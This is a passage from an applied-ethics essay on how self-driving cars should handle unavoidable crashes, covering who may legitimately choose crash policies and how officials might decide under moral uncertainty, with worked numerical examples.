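The agent should flip the switch under one ranking and push the bystander under the other.

Huemer argues that ranked rules have the same problem with risk as absolute bans. If a higher rule always comes first, even a tiny chance of breaking it could outweigh any benefit under a lower one. Rosen and colleagues' formula avoids this because its ranking isn't quite strict. With weights of 200 and 1, an agent that could save all five people would improve its score by accepting up to about a 0.5% risk of a forbidden push. But a larger group wouldn't justify a larger risk if the designers rescaled the harm mark to match. Saving thirty people on the track could still add at most 1 to the weighted total, while a certain push would subtract 200.

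To use this method in a car, a programmer would have to list the norms, rank them, choose β, and write a test to detect violations of each norm. Detecting that the car has steered into a lawful pedestrian requires knowing what the signal showed and where the car would otherwise have gone. Rare violations are also easy to miss. By default, Rosen and colleagues' software estimates each mark from 100 runs. An agent that breaks the top norm in an average of one run in 200 has a 61% chance of completing all 100 without breaking it. When Rosen and colleagues tried existing methods for training agents to act safely, they found important limitations even in these simple worlds.

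### Morality without principles

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that morality needs principles. His *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) defends particularism, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Ross thought that a promise always counts for something, and Dancy disagrees. A green signal normally gives a pedestrian a claim to the road, but not if the signal is broken and shows green to everyone. One could add "unless the signal is broken" to the principle, but a particularist would expect to find further exceptions. The German commission's rule 8 comes close to this view by making choices between lives depend on the specific situation, although rule 9 allows no exceptions.

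A particularist programmer would have to train the car on judgements about many detailed cases, because she couldn't give it a list of rules or a fixed set of weights. Neural networks can learn patterns from such cases that nobody could state briefly. But pedestrians need to know how cars will behave before stepping off the kerb, and a regulator needs to know before approving the cars. If no principle describes what the software has learned, the regulator can only test individual cases. After a crash, the manufacturer might be unable to give the boy's parents any general reason why the car stayed on course.

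## Deciding who may choose the policy

Even if a manufacturer gave the boy's parents an excellent reason for its crash policy, they could still object that nobody had given a car company the right to choose it. Their objection concerns legitimacy, the standing of a person or body to impose a decision on people who disagree with it. A policy can be correct or legitimate without being both.

Suppose that staying on course is morally correct, and that an engineer who is sure of this adds the policy to every car without telling her employer, the regulator or the public. She had no right to impose the policy, even though it is correct. Now suppose that a parliament hears witnesses, debates the question and votes for swerving. The parliament was entitled to make this mistaken decision, and people on the losing side have a reason to follow the law while they campaign to change it.

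Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, gives the example of eating meat. Even if everyone agreed it was wrong, they might still deny that a private company had the authority to regulate it. Perhaps only a government may do so, or perhaps nobody should.

A body's legitimacy depends at least partly on what it decides, not just on whether it follows a proper procedure. If a parliament voted that cars should spare white people first, many people would deny that it had any right to impose this, however fair the vote.

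### Manufacturers and owners

Manufacturers already make many of these choices. A letter in *How Driverless Cars Think* (Issues in Science and Technology) points out that the safest way to drive sometimes breaks the law, for example when all the other cars are speeding. The developer has to decide whether safety or legality should come first, because the technology doesn't determine this. Manufacturers also know what their software can do and can correct a mistake in every car within days.

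The argument against letting companies choose is that they answer to their customers, not to the people on the crossing. Surveys have found that people would rather buy a car that protects its passengers, so companies have a commercial reason to favour passengers. The letter calls for public debate about what developers should have to disclose about the values built into their cars. Disclosure would help buyers and regulators, but the boy would still have no say in which company's car comes towards him.

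In *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?*, Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez expect that companies might want to run their fleets under their own codes of ethics. They think society should resist this and treat all automated vehicles in a territory as a single fleet with common rules. Common rules would benefit pedestrians because, if one company's cars swerve and another's stay on course, an adult who crosses with the signal can't tell from the kerb which rule applies to him.

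Owners have a better claim when their own lives are at stake. The philosopher Jason Millar made this case in 2014 with his tunnel problem. A car with one passenger is approaching a narrow mountain tunnel when a child trips and falls in front of the entrance. The car must either hit the child or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel, which will kill the passenger. Millar compares this to an end-of-life decision. He thinks engineers shouldn't make it for the passenger, just as doctors shouldn't make end-of-life decisions for patients who can make their own. In an online reader poll about the case, 44% of respondents wanted the passenger to decide, 33% preferred lawmakers and 12% chose the designers or manufacturers.

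The comparison with medicine supports a passenger's right to give up her own life, but not the child's. A patient who refuses treatment gives up her own life, as does a passenger who tells her car to swerve. But a passenger who tells it to go straight gives up the child's life, and no patient has a comparable right.

In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor propose giving passengers a dial. At one end the car puts other people first, at the other it puts its passengers first, and in the middle it treats everyone alike. The manufacturer would have to make sure the car carries out the passenger's choice. Suppose going straight on has a 90% chance of killing a child and swerving has a 40% chance of killing the passenger. If the child's life has a weight of 1 and the passenger's has a weight of *w*, the car swerves when 0.4*w* is less than 0.9, which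 means when *w* is less than 2.25. The car therefore swerves if the passenger chooses the middle setting, where *w* is 1, but goes straight on if she values her own life three times as highly as the child's.

The knob has no effect in the case of the boy and the adult, because the passengers are in no danger. An owner or passenger who wanted to choose between those two would have to argue that buying or hailing a car gives her authority over strangers.

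### Gogoll and Müller's prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue that owners would be better off without the choice, even from a selfish point of view. Pan's slides, *Autonomous cars* (2022), summarise their example. Three people travel in two cars, and each is equally likely to be the one travelling alone. The cars then get into a dilemma in which everyone in one of them must die. If both cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies. If each car protects its own passengers, and either is equally likely to be the one that can act, there is an equal chance of one or two deaths, which averages 1.5 instead of 1.

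One of the three, Johanna, can choose her own setting. A car with two people in it protects them under either setting, so her choice matters only when she is alone and her car is the one that can act. On these assumptions, her chance of dying in the dilemma is as follows:

| | The others minimise deaths | The others protect themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 33% | 67% |
| Johanna protects herself | 17% | 50% |

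Whatever the others do, Johanna is safer if her car protects her. The others can reason the same way, so all three choose the selfish setting and each has a 50% chance of dying. If all three had chosen to minimise deaths, the chance would have been 33%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting is in everybody's interest.

The argument assumes that people care mainly about their own survival, which may be too pessimistic. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, put 189 people through driving dilemmas in virtual reality and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves to save others. In a representative German survey, Krügel found that people would accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. If Johanna is like them, she may choose the setting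 that minimises deaths even if no law requires it. But nobody was in danger in the simulation or the survey, and people may choose differently when they set up their own car.

Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, are less optimistic. They expect that people who could program their cars to detect personal features would choose to save their own families or people like themselves. Minorities would then be at greater risk than if one rule applied to everyone. Savulescu and colleagues think governments may have to offer incentives for more ethical cars, or even force people to use them.

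Forcing people to follow a common rule needs its own justification. A Philosophical Disquisitions article (2017) on a crash algorithm based on John Rawls's ideas explains that a state can get people out of a prisoner's dilemma by threatening those who don't cooperate, but that liberals need a morally defensible reason for such threats. Gogoll and Müller's reason is that everyone gains. That reason doesn't apply to the case of the boy and the adult, because one person dies whichever setting the cars have, so a common rule doesn't reduce deaths at the crossing itself. The best argument for a common rule there is that it lets people know what the cars will do.

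*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory. Nobody would then need to decide who may choose them. But Bergmann and colleagues point out that wanting cars simply to brake and stay on course is itself a moral position, though people who hold it often think they have avoided the moral question.

### Experts, voters and parliaments

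An expert commission has time to study the engineering and the law, and its members needn't worry about selling cars or winning elections. Savulescu and colleagues expect policymakers to be better informed and more competent moral judges than most of the public. But they warn against replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few". Philosophers' lives and temperaments may be unusual, and there is evidence that the wording of a case affects their intuitions too.

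Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues ask what would happen if some philosophers discovered the true moral theory and explained it to legislators. Other experts would probably give conflicting advice, and the legislators would still have to decide what to do about the disagreement. This is a good reason not to give experts the final decision, but it is no reason to stop asking them for advice. Germany's commission on automated driving had an advisory role, and its rules bound nobody until parliament put some of them into law.

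The case for letting voters decide is that they bear the risks and each has an equal say. But some people who bear the risks can't vote, since the boy is eight and the adult may be a tourist. Savulescu and colleagues also cite John Stuart Mill's warning that prevailing opinion can oppress people as effectively as a government can. Himmelreich asks whether majority support for a policy is enough to justify forcing everyone to comply. A second vote can't answer that question, because the minority could reasonably ask it about that vote too.

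A parliament can hear evidence, bind every manufacturer and revise its decisions, and voters can replace its members. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think it could legitimately require cars to put pedestrians' safety first in most circumstances, because pedestrians are the weaker party. They say this would not favour one part of society over another, since everybody can walk one day and travel by car the next. That isn't quite true, because someone who can hardly walk and goes everywhere by car would bear more of the risk and get less of the protection.

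Legislators also can't foresee every situation. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagines a car that stops suddenly in front of a small branch because the law forbids crossing a double yellow line, causing a crash with the vehicles behind it. Some writers infer that cars need moral algorithms as well as laws. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues reply that the law already has a doctrine of necessity, which can excuse breaking a rule to prevent a greater harm. This doctrine resolves the branch case, but it is less useful to the engineer at the crossing, who would have to know whether the boy's death is a greater harm than the adult's.

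Parliaments therefore leave much of the detail to regulators, who know more about the technology but whom voters can't remove. A regulator's authority comes from the law that set it up, and people have more reason to accept its decisions if it publishes explanations and they can challenge the decisions in court. Companies may try to influence both parliaments and regulators, and a regulator that depends on manufacturers for information is especially vulnerable to their influence.

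These candidates could share the decision. Parliament could rule out some policies, a regulator could write detailed requirements with expert advice, and manufacturers could work out how to meet them. Himmelreich suggests that passengers might set at least some of the driving parameters. That is easy to accept when they are choosing between a fast route and a smooth one, but much harder when the fast route passes a school.

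### Crash policies as a political problem

Himmelreich thinks writers on self-driving cars have made a basic mistake by asking only what an individual should do. His example is the left turn across oncoming traffic. Small risks add up over a large fleet, as they do at a crosswalk, so developers must decide whether the cars should drive around the block instead.

He doesn't think a moral theory can settle this, because it is an open question whether any one theory is correct. Even if one were, people should be free to do what they believe is right and to make certain mistakes. Surveys can show how much people disagree, but offer little help in resolving the disagreement. Himmelreich therefore turns to political philosophy for three further ideas:

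- Reasonable pluralism is the recognition that people often disagree for good reasons. One engineer may care most about the years of life the boy would lose and another about the adult's reliance on the signal, and neither is being ignorant or selfish.
- Human agency is people's ability to run their own lives. Within reasonable limits they should decide for themselves, and those who decide for others should try to decide as those others would.
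- Legitimate authority concerns who may make a rule and why anyone should obey it. Himmelreich wants corporations to open up decisions about people's liberty, safety or opportunities, for example through government regulation or public deliberation.

Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues want to separate morality from politics more sharply. In their view, a moral question is "What shall I do?", asked with regard to other people's interests, while a political question is "What shall we do?", asked with regard to a community's ends and means. A driver whose brakes fail faces a moral question, and the legislators who regulate self-driving cars face a political one. The car faces neither, since it can't wonder about anything. On this view, legislators should treat people's moral opinions as social facts that bear on whether a law will work, and shouldn't look for the morally correct answer.

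Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues want legislators to serve the community's general ends, such as security, freedom and well-being, rather than add up preferences about traffic or take a vote on each policy. They suggest identifying those ends through consensus conferences, in which citizens talk to experts and consider the public good. They accept that a community might rank freedom far above safety, as some do in their gun laws.

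Like the simple form of relativism, this approach could justify a racist crash policy if it served the community's ends. Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues could reply that anyone may still condemn the policy morally. But they hold that politics and morality each come first from their own point of view, which doesn't help a legislator decide which point of view to act on.

Rawls's idea of public reason keeps morality and politics closer together. He thought that people who are free to think for themselves will always disagree about religion and morality. A law on a fundamental matter therefore needs a justification that all reasonable citizens can accept. For a crash policy, one would first identify the commitments people share, perhaps including a right to life, freedom of movement and equal standing before the law. One would then look for the most plausible way to fit these together, revising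 any of them if necessary.

Suppose a car can give a cyclist more room, but only by increasing its own risk of scraping a parked van. A utilitarian may support this because the cyclist would suffer the worst injury. A deontologist may support it because the car brought the danger to the cyclist. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus. He thought it would last longer than a bargain between groups, which either side may abandon once it becomes strong enough. But people may not reach the same agreement about the boy and the adult. Most want to protect both children and those who obey the signal, so several policies may fit the values citizens share. Someone must then choose among them by another method, such as a vote.

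### Keeling's reply

Himmelreich argued in 2018 that trolley cases are about what an individual should choose, whereas society has to find a compromise. Any answer taken from such a case relies on moral principles that many people reject, so it won't get the broad acceptance that a crash policy needs. Keeling calls this the Wrong Question Argument.

He agrees that a policy needs broad acceptance, but sees no reason why one based on moral principles couldn't get it. The best arguments for laws against theft and murder are partly moral, and most people accept those laws. He also denies that acceptance is enough. In the strict sense, a social choice problem is one in which people's preferences together fully determine the answer. If that were true of crash policies, nobody could object to an immoral policy that those preferences supported. And if killing someone is worse than letting someone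 die, that is a reason to design cars accordingly even where the public doesn't recognise the difference, though other reasons may outweigh it.

Keeling's reply succeeds against the claim that morality has no place in the decision. Himmelreich's 2020 article doesn't depend on that claim, since it says only that moral philosophy isn't sufficient. Both can agree that trolley cases supply some of the arguments that people bring to a compromise. But trolley cases don't establish how much weight a legislator should give an argument that half of the country rejects. If a philosopher shows that killing is worse than letting die, the legislator has a reason to keep the car on course, but showing this doesn't give the philosopher the right to impose that policy on her.

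### Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice

Savulescu and colleagues have designed a procedure that combines public opinion with moral theory. It is a collective version of reflective equilibrium. The judgements come from the public, and the people who test them against moral principles are policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, scientists and ordinary citizens. The procedure has roughly these steps:

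1. Collect data on what the public thinks, and discard answers that depend on wording, mood or an unrepresentative sample. Where possible, check whether people act as they say they would.
2. Let smaller groups, such as citizens' juries, discuss the question and identify the values behind the answers.
3. Compare each remaining preference with the moral theories that philosophers take seriously, and with relevant guidelines.
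4. Reject a preference that all or most reasonable theories oppose, however popular it is. Give a popular preference more weight the more theories support it.
5. Pass the resulting policy to the ordinary democratic process, and later check what the cars actually do.

People who disagree about which theory is true can still take part in the procedure, because it doesn't try to settle that question. Savulescu and colleagues apply it to three preferences from the Moral Machine and to one from another study, a preference for saving people without disabilities. They compare all four with a strict Kantian view, utilitarianism and contractualism. The contractualist asks what people would choose if they didn't know which person in the dilemma they would be.

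| Public preference | Kantian view | Utilitarianism | Contractualism | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Opposes | Supports | Supports | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save women before men | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes | Rejected |
| Save the young before the old | Opposes | Supports | Probably supports if the gap is large | More deliberation |
| Save people without disabilities first | Opposes | Depends on how disability affects well-being | May support in very severe cases | More evidence and deliberation |

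The qualification about age comes from a study of scarce intensive care. Participants generally chose to save the patient who would live much longer, but tended to prefer a coin toss when the difference was small, such as 40 years against 41. When the choice was between saving five lives and saving one, 107 of 109 people chose the five, and the other two wanted to toss a coin. The boy is 40 years younger than the adult, so utilitarians and contractualists would probably favour him. But these calculations leave out the signal, and under the procedure the case would go back for more deliberation.

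The screening in step 1 should have been stricter. Savulescu and colleagues consider the Moral Machine's results robust because the sample was huge, demographics made little difference, and written and pictorial versions gave similar answers. But Bigman and Gray had already found that most people chose to ignore age when given that option. Step 1 seems to be where a preference should be screened out if it disappears when people can decline to express it.

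Step 4 also depends on how one counts theories. If Ross's theory and Kant's each had their own entry in the table, the result for age might change even though nobody had learned anything new about age. Whoever lists the serious theories therefore has a good deal of power. Savulescu and colleagues prefer to take the list from moral philosophy, which brings back some of their own worry about the unusual few. They admit that they have no method for cases in which some theories support a popular preference and others reject it.

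In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair propose a way to settle such cases. They defend the public's role in regulation, and Hölzer quotes their view that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill". They would add human rights to the procedure as a tie-breaker. Surveys and theories disagree about age, but human rights include a right to equality, and most jurisdictions ban age discrimination. They therefore conclude that cars should ignore age.

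Hölzer likes the proposal but doubts that it adds an independent reason. The Kantian view already forbids distinctions by age, so appealing to human rights may just count the same moral argument twice. He also notes that a tie-breaker can rule out a policy and still leave several others. A car that ignores age could still follow the signal, stay on course or choose at random, and none of these obviously violates a human right.

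Paulo and Kirchmair suggest that their book's most important finding may be that most people want to protect the larger group. They report that when participants in Bigman and Gray's study could choose equal treatment, 81.6% still wanted to save more lives and only 17.9% chose equality. Hölzer, who reviewed the book, thinks these figures are the wrong way round, because the study's supplementary data appear to show 81.6% choosing equal treatment. If he is right, even the preference for saving more people, the clearest success in the table, should be re-examined at step 1.

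### Who decides at the end of 2026

In practice, governments set general limits and manufacturers write software that stays within them. Some of the limits come from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, where governments negotiate technical rules for vehicles. The European Union then makes these rules binding on its members. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over. According to Hölzer, it allows a car to swerve away from an imminent collision only under three conditions:

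- Swerving must be at least as safe as braking, for the people in the car and for other road users.
- It must not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It must not force another vehicle in the target lane to brake unmanageably hard.

Swerving into the adult would break the second condition, so a car under this rule would have to stay on course and hit the boy. The regulation covers roads that pedestrians may not use, so it wasn't written for cases like this. Hölzer nevertheless expects the rules for partly automated cars to influence those for driverless ones, and cites them in his case for braking by default. He works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, though he wrote the article as a doctoral student. A duty to brake would suit manufacturers, who would have fewer manoeuvres to justify, but that doesn't count against his point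 that swerving creates risks that are hard to predict.

The same UN body has also worked on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which relies on manufacturers to make a documented case that their systems are safe. In such a case, a manufacturer can show how often a car will crash without explaining why it should hit one person rather than another.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the central role to the transport secretary, who must prepare a statement of safety principles after consulting organisations that represent the industry, road users and the cause of road safety. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. Officials then use them to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. In 2025, the government said it expected to bring the Act fully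 into effect in the second half of 2027.

The comparison with a careful driver gives little guidance at the crossing, because a careful and competent driver whose brakes had failed might hit either the boy or the adult. A court would be more interested in why the brakes failed. An improvement in overall safety can also hide an unfair change. Hölzer warns that a system that reduces crashes may shift harm from passengers to more vulnerable road users. If yearly deaths fell from 100 passengers and 100 pedestrians to 20 passengers and 120 pedestrians, the roads would be safer overall, but pedestrians would have good reason to complain.

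German law goes further by forbidding cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics, but it doesn't specify what they should do instead. In all three systems, therefore, elected governments have made part of the decision, and manufacturers may have to make the rest, subject to official approval.

### Whether fair procedures avoid metaethics

Choosing the policy by a fair procedure still leaves an official with a question about moral truth. People who disagree about the boy can agree to accept the result of a vote, but they need some reason to think the procedure is fair. The usual reason is that people are free and equal, so nobody may rule over others without a justification they could accept. That is a moral claim, and not every society has believed it. Some have let only men or property owners vote and thought this fair.

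A relativist can say that people are free and equal according to the morality of liberal democracies, which is enough to justify a fair procedure in a society that already believes in equality. But if most people in another society think elders should decide, Pölzler's simple definition of relativism implies that it is right for that society to let them. The young people whom the elders ignore can complain, but the relativist can't say their complaint is correct by their own society's standards.

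Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues say that they are not moral relativists and deny that their political approach is relativistic in any harmful way. A policy may be good in one community and bad in another, but the test is always whether it serves the community's ends. That gives legislators a common standard, but it doesn't explain why the ends of the young should count as much as those of the elders in determining the community's ends.

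A realist can say that people are equal whatever their society believes, so the elders wrong the young by ignoring them. She then has to defend this claim against people who deny it, and explain why she would accept a vote that goes against what she believes is the truth about the boy. She might accept it because she may be mistaken, or because one of the moral truths, if there are any, may be that having the right answer doesn't entitle her to impose it on everyone else.

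Public reason is meant to avoid this dispute by starting from commitments citizens already share. Realists, constructivists and expressivists can all say that people are free and equal, even though they disagree about what makes this true or whether anything does. They can therefore take part in the same citizens' jury. But public reason itself still needs a justification. In *Autonomy, Community, and the Justification of Public Reason*, Andersson examines two recent justifications, one based on the ideal of political autonomy and the other on the value of political community. He argues that in realistic circumstances both will often become reasons to oppose public reason.

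An official in a liberal democracy can probably run a fair consultation without deciding whether there are moral facts. But she will still need an answer for anyone who asks why the boy's interests should count as much as the adult's when only the adult can vote.

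## Choosing a policy while the moral theory is in doubt

An official may still be unsure what the car should do after a fair consultation. She may know all the facts about the crossing, including how many years of life each person could lose, and still not know whether those years matter more than who has the right of way. This doubt about which moral theory is right is called moral uncertainty.

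*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) argues that most people should be less certain about morality than they are, because ethics is difficult, equally thoughtful people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In psychological research, people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can score moral answers this way, but it would be surprising if people judged their own reliability better in ethics than elsewhere.

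In 2017, Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim asked how engineers should program a driverless car when the person entitled to choose its ethics is morally uncertain. In the same year, Kyle Bogosian proposed that machines should themselves be uncertain about morality. *Accounting for Context* (2026) mentions both works. According to *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), Bogosian argued against simply picking one theory because moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to work together, and because any one of many rival theories is unlikely to be right.

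Harman (2015) argues that moral doubt makes no difference to what people should do. If morality requires the car to swerve, the official should make it swerve, however unsure she is. Otherwise, Harman thinks, people who believe a false moral view would be blameless for acting on it, and they aren't. Someone who sincerely believed that cars should spare white people first would still be to blame for programming them that way.

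Harman may be right about blame, but an official can't follow the advice to do what morality requires without knowing what it requires. MacAskill and colleagues describe a diner, Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter morally. The risotto can't be the morally worse choice and may be the better one, so ordering the foie gras seems careless even if animal welfare turns out not to matter.

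### Following the likeliest theory

Suppose the official divides her confidence among four views of the boy and adult case. Her credence in a view is how confident she is in it, from 0 to 1. The other numbers show how good or bad each option is if that view is true. All the numbers are invented.

| View | Credence | Stay on course (the boy dies) | Swerve (the adult dies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theory that gives weight to youth | 0.40 | −10 | −6 |
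| A theory of rights of way | 0.35 | −5 | −12 |
| Relativism, where the local majority would spare the boy | 0.15 | −10 | −6 |
| Error theory | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest method, which Edward Gracely recommended in 1996, is to follow the theory with the highest credence. Here, the theory that gives weight to youth has the highest credence, so the car should swerve.

But the result depends on how the official counts theories. Suppose she notices that her favourite is two theories, one that counts the years of life lost (0.22) and one that recognises a special duty to children (0.18). The theory of rights of way, at 0.35, is now the most likely, so the car should stay on course, even though she is as confident as before that it should spare the boy.

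Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman tried to fix this by treating two versions as one theory only if the person is certain that they will not conflict in any situation she faces. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people would then have very little credence in any one theory. They imagine someone with a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different theories that give priority to the worse off. If utilitarianism permits an option that the other 98 theories forbid, Gustafsson and Torpman's rule requires her to choose it.

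The official could instead choose the option that is most likely to be right. Swerving is right on views with a combined credence of 0.55, and staying on course is right on a view with a credence of 0.35, so by this rule the car should swerve no matter how she divides the theories. This is an improvement, but it still ignores how much is at stake on each view.

Gustafsson himself now argues against following the likeliest theory. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, he shows that the method can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices on every theory the person takes seriously. Suppose, for example, that the official has a credence of 0.6 in the youth theory and 0.4 in the theory of rights of way. She adopts a policy that is 1 point better than the existing one on the first theory and 5 points worse on the second. A persuasive colleague then reverses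 her credences, and she adopts another policy that is 1 point better on the theory of rights of way and 5 points worse on the youth theory. The result is 4 points worse than doing nothing on both theories.

### Averaging over the theories

An official who considers the stakes would have rejected both of those policies, because each has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. MacAskill and colleagues call this method maximising expected choiceworthiness. The choiceworthiness of an option is the strength of the reasons for choosing it, and the official should choose the option *A* with the highest value of

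EC(*A*) = Σ C(Tᵢ) · CWᵢ(*A*)

C(Tᵢ) is her credence in theory Tᵢ, and CWᵢ(*A*) is the choiceworthiness of the option if that theory is true. For the boy and the adult, the sums are:

- Stay on course: 0.40 × (−10) + 0.35 × (−5) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.10 × 0 = −7.25
- Swerve: 0.40 × (−6) + 0.35 × (−12) + 0.15 × (−6) + 0.10 × 0 = −7.50

The car should therefore stay on course, although both earlier methods favoured swerving. The options differ by 7 points on the theory of rights of way and by only 4 on the youth theory and relativism.

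MacAskill and colleagues support the method with the case of Susan, a doctor who can give a drug to a human patient, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. She is evenly divided over whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters morally. If it does, giving the whole drug to the human is extremely wrong. If it doesn't, giving the whole drug to the chimpanzee is extremely wrong. Splitting the drug is only slightly wrong either way, so it seems the sensible choice. The other two methods rule it out because it isn't the best option on any theory Susan takes seriously.

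They also argue that moral doubt can be treated like other kinds of doubt. It can make sense to give a moral theory a probability of 0.4 even if the theory is either necessarily true or necessarily false. The 1,000th digit of π is also a matter of necessity, and someone who hasn't worked it out can still reasonably pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is a 7. People may not even know whether their doubt is moral or factual. Someone may be unsure whether a chicken is a person because she doesn't know what chickens experience, or because she doesn't know what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to find out which before deciding what to eat.

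These arguments give good reason to consider both how confident we are in each moral theory and how much is at stake according to it. But they depend on the assumption that a unit of value on one theory's scale is worth the same as a unit on another's.

### Comparing values across theories

Multiplying all of a theory's values by 1.5 doesn't change its judgements, just as converting metres to feet doesn't change which of two roads is longer. The youth theory's judgements are therefore the same with −15 and −9 as with −10 and −6. But the expected values become −9.25 for staying on course and −8.70 for swerving, so the car should now swerve. Any multiplier above about 1.16 reverses the result.

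The official therefore needs a reason to prefer one scale to another. She could look for a judgment that two theories share and use it to put their values on a common scale. Suppose killing the adult is equally bad under the youth theory and the theory of rights of way. The youth theory's −6 must then equal −12, so she doubles its values, and the car should swerve (−9.90 against −11.25). If killing the boy is equally bad under both theories instead, the youth theory's −10 must equal −5, so she halves its values, and the car should stay on course (−5.25 against −6.30). Both assumptions are reasonable, and she can't tell from the theories which is correct.

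MacAskill and colleagues make a rough comparison of this kind for Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the poor. They put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. On the ordinary view, it would be wrong to refuse to save a drowning child at that price, and they think it would still be wrong if the money bought only a one in ten chance of saving the child. They are much less sure about a one in a hundred chance. They infer that giving the money, if Singer is right, matters at least ten times as much as keeping it does if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as much.

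An estimate that rough is good enough for some decisions. If the official had a credence of 0.9 in one theory and the stakes were similar on the others, she wouldn't need an exact scale. But at the crossing, a 16% change reverses the result, and nobody has a method nearly that precise. MacAskill (2019) likewise argues that we can't draw practical conclusions directly from moral uncertainty, partly because several comparisons between theories may be reasonable.

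When theories' values can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues fall back on rescaling each theory so that its values have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. If the official does this for the two options at the crossing, every theory that prefers one option has the same gap between them. Only the credences then matter, and they favor swerving by 0.55 to 0.35. The result could change if she measured the spread over a longer list of options. Gustafsson extends his criticism to this method and others that avoid comparing values across theories.

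Absolute principles cause the most extreme version of the problem. Suppose the official gives a credence of 0.01 to the view that steering into a lawful pedestrian is infinitely wrong. The expected value of swerving is then minus infinity, whatever her other moral views. If she also gives a credence of 0.01 to an absolute ban on running over children, the expected value of staying on course is minus infinity too, and the method can no longer rank the options. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) argues for this reason that maximising expected choiceworthiness is a poor method for artificial agents.

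MacAskill and colleagues don't think the official can escape by giving absolutist theories a credence of zero, since then no evidence could ever change her mind. They point out that uncertainty about facts raises the same difficulty, because anyone who gives some credence to an infinitely good heaven faces it too. They are right that moral uncertainty isn't uniquely to blame, but a programmer still needs an answer. More usefully, they suggest that an absolutist theory may only rank the options, without implying how much worse one is than another. The official could then give the theory a vote weighted by her credence in it, and it would no longer outweigh everything else.

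### A parliament of theories

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) extends the idea of voting. The official imagines a parliament in which delegates represent each theory in proportion to her credence in it, and she does what the parliament would decide. Of 100 seats, the youth theory has 40, the theory of rights of way 35, relativism 15 and error theory 10. If the delegates vote only on the crossing and the error theorists abstain, swerving wins by 55 to 35.

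The result can change if the delegates also vote on another issue. Suppose the parliament must decide whether cars should slow down near schools. The 40 youth delegates are in favour. The rights delegates are mildly opposed because drivers are entitled to use the road at the speed limit, and the relativists are opposed because the local majority dislikes delays. On its own, the slowdown would fail by 50 votes to 40. But if the youth delegates care more about schools than about the crossing, and the rights delegates the reverse, they can trade votes. Their combined 75 votes are enough to pass the slowdown and keep the car on course.

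Each group only has to know which question matters more by its own theory, so neither has to compare its values with the other's. Dividing the youth theory in two makes no difference, since the two parties would still have 40 seats between them. But the official has to invent the rules, and she could change the decision about the boy by leaving schools off the agenda. The relativists also lose both votes after the deal, although they were on the winning side of both before it. A real parliament has similar problems, but its members can object to the agenda.

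### Doubt about metaethics

The table treats relativism and error theory as if they were rivals to the two theories of normative ethics. This works for the simple form of relativism, because a survey can establish what the majority believes, and that belief ranks the options. Realism and constructivism don't rank the options. If the official divides her credence of 0.40 in the youth theory between a realist version and a constructivist version, both with values of −10 and −6, the totals stay the same, so being undecided between realism and constructivism doesn't affect which policy she chooses for the car.

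Metaethics could still affect the comparison between theories. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, proposes that the theories' content, including the metaethical claims that explain their values, should determine how people compare them. Suppose a constructivist bases both the youth theory and the theory of rights of way on the complaints people could reasonably make. She can then compare the boy's complaint with the adult's on a single scale. A realist who thinks lost years and violated rights are unrelated kinds of badness has no such scale.

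Expressivism is harder to fit into the table. MacAskill and colleagues think that moral uncertainty is a significant problem for views on which moral judgements aren't beliefs. The official can be fairly sure that swerving is slightly wrong, or she can doubt that it is wrong but be convinced that it is gravely wrong if it is wrong at all. She needs one number for her confidence and another for the seriousness of the wrong. An attitude such as disapproval seems to have only one strength, so it is unclear how an attitude could supply both numbers. So if expressivism is true, she may need a new account of what the credence column means before she can add a row for it.

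Error theory looks easier, because its zeros add nothing to either total. If the official leaves it out and divides the other credences by 0.9 so that they add up to 1, the totals become about −8.06 and −8.33, and staying on course still wins. Even someone with a credence of 0.99 in error theory could decide by the remaining 0.01. (She could not do this by following the likeliest theory, since error theory would then be her favourite and would give her no instruction.)

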